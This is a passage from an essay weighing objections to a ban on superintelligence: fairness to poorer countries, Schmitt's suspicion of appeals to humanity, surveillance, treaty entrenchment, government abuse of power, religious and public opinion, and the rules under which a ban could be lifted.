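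The poor would also face the same risk of extinction as everyone else, but a Kenyan farmer would probably get a much smaller share of the profits than an OpenAI shareholder if things went well. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa both signed the leaders' call, which asks for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. Governments that impose a ban could make it fairer by paying for ordinary medical research and treatment in the countries that would otherwise lose most.

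### "Whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat"

The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt distrusted anyone who claimed to act for humanity. In *The Concept of the Political* (1932), he adapted a remark by the French anarchist Proudhon into the warning that whoever invokes humanity wants to cheat. Schmitt thought that a state that fights in humanity's name is still pursuing its own interests, but claims for itself a word that also applies to its enemies. It can then treat those enemies as outside humanity and do anything to them. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933, which is a reason to be wary of him, but his suspicion is reasonable. For example, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have.

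Schmitt also wrote that humanity as such cannot wage war because it has no enemy, at least not on this planet. A hostile superintelligence would be such an enemy, but this answers only part of his objection, because governments would enforce a ban against engineers, companies and other countries long before such a machine existed.

#### Surveillance

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, a government has to look for people who break it. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considers what it would take to stop individuals from using a technology that would let almost anyone destroy civilisation. His most extreme example is a device that everybody wears round the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously.

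Inspectors would not need intrusive surveillance while training still takes very large data centres, where few people's privacy is at stake. If training became efficient enough, though, they might have to monitor computers in people's homes. The fear of surveillance is therefore a weak objection to a moratorium of a few years, but a strong one to a permanent ban.

#### Entrenchment

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967, while the other members promised not to acquire any. The five agreed to negotiate disarmament, but all of them still have nuclear weapons. India never joined the treaty and has long called it discriminatory. A ban on superintelligence that exempted military laboratories would create the same division between those allowed to have the technology and those forbidden to.

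Defenders of a ban can answer that it should have no exemptions, as with the treaty on biological weapons. That would remove the worst inequality, but not all of it. Countries that already had the best permitted systems might keep their lead, and those with the best spies would do most of the policing.

#### Abuse

An official who can stop dangerous AI projects can also stop critics' projects. Roytburg reports that after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump wrote that his administration had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and singled him out by name. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*,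 November 2026). The American bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026), and the president would normally choose its head.

These events also support the case for a ban, because they show that a government can punish an AI company without one. A rule with a definite trigger, such as an amount of computation, gives officials less room for favouritism than a general power to block whatever seems risky. The defenders' best reply is that a company or government with an obedient superintelligence would have far more power to abuse than any inspector. This is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but less so if it is fifty years away, because inspectors could abuse their powers throughout that time while the ban prevented nothing.

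### What churches and publics say

Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) reports that he later told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them. Such institutions could enforce either a ban or a system of licences. The Pope leads about 1.4 billion Catholics, but they did not give him a mandate on AI policy.

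Polls let the public express its views more directly, and most respondents in polls from 2025 favoured strict limits. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent of Britons supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proved safe and controllable, while 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

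Campaign groups paid for both polls, but the results are too lopsided for that to fully explain them. The wording is a bigger problem, because the American figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would welcome superintelligence once it is safe. It therefore shows majority support for waiting, but not for a permanent ban. Neither poll measured how many people would still support a ban if it delayed a cancer treatment or let China get ahead.

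People also answer questions about things they know nothing about. When researchers asked residents of Cincinnati around 1980 about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist, about a third gave an opinion. Most people have heard of AI, but superintelligence is less familiar, and its meaning may be about to change. Trump told the UN that American government documents would from now on use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If the public adopts this usage, people asked about banning superintelligence will think the question is about banning chatbots.

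### What would it take to lift a ban?

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is a broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, could report on whether scientists agree, but somebody would still have to decide how much dissent a consensus allows. There is no obvious way to judge whether public buy-in is strong enough.

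Pollsters could measure buy-in roughly, but they would have to describe the estimated risk, the likely benefits and who would receive them, then ask the same question in every large country over several years. A government would still have to choose between counting people and counting countries. India and China have 35 per cent of the world's population, so if 90 per cent of their people said yes and only 30 per cent of everyone else did, worldwide support would be 51 per cent. It would be strange to call that strong buy-in, so a better rule might require a clear majority in every region of the world. A randomly chosen assembly could check whether people still agreed after hearing the arguments.

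The legal rule for lifting a ban could matter as much as public opinion. Suppose 100 countries sign a treaty that they can end only by unanimous agreement, and each is 99 per cent likely to agree once the evidence of safety is good. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 37 per cent. But one country capable of building a superintelligence could end the ban in practice by leaving the treaty, whatever the other 99 wanted. If the treaty expired every five years unless two-thirds of its members renewed it, no single country could keep the ban in place forever. Every company that hoped to build a superintelligence would also have an expiry date to prepare for.
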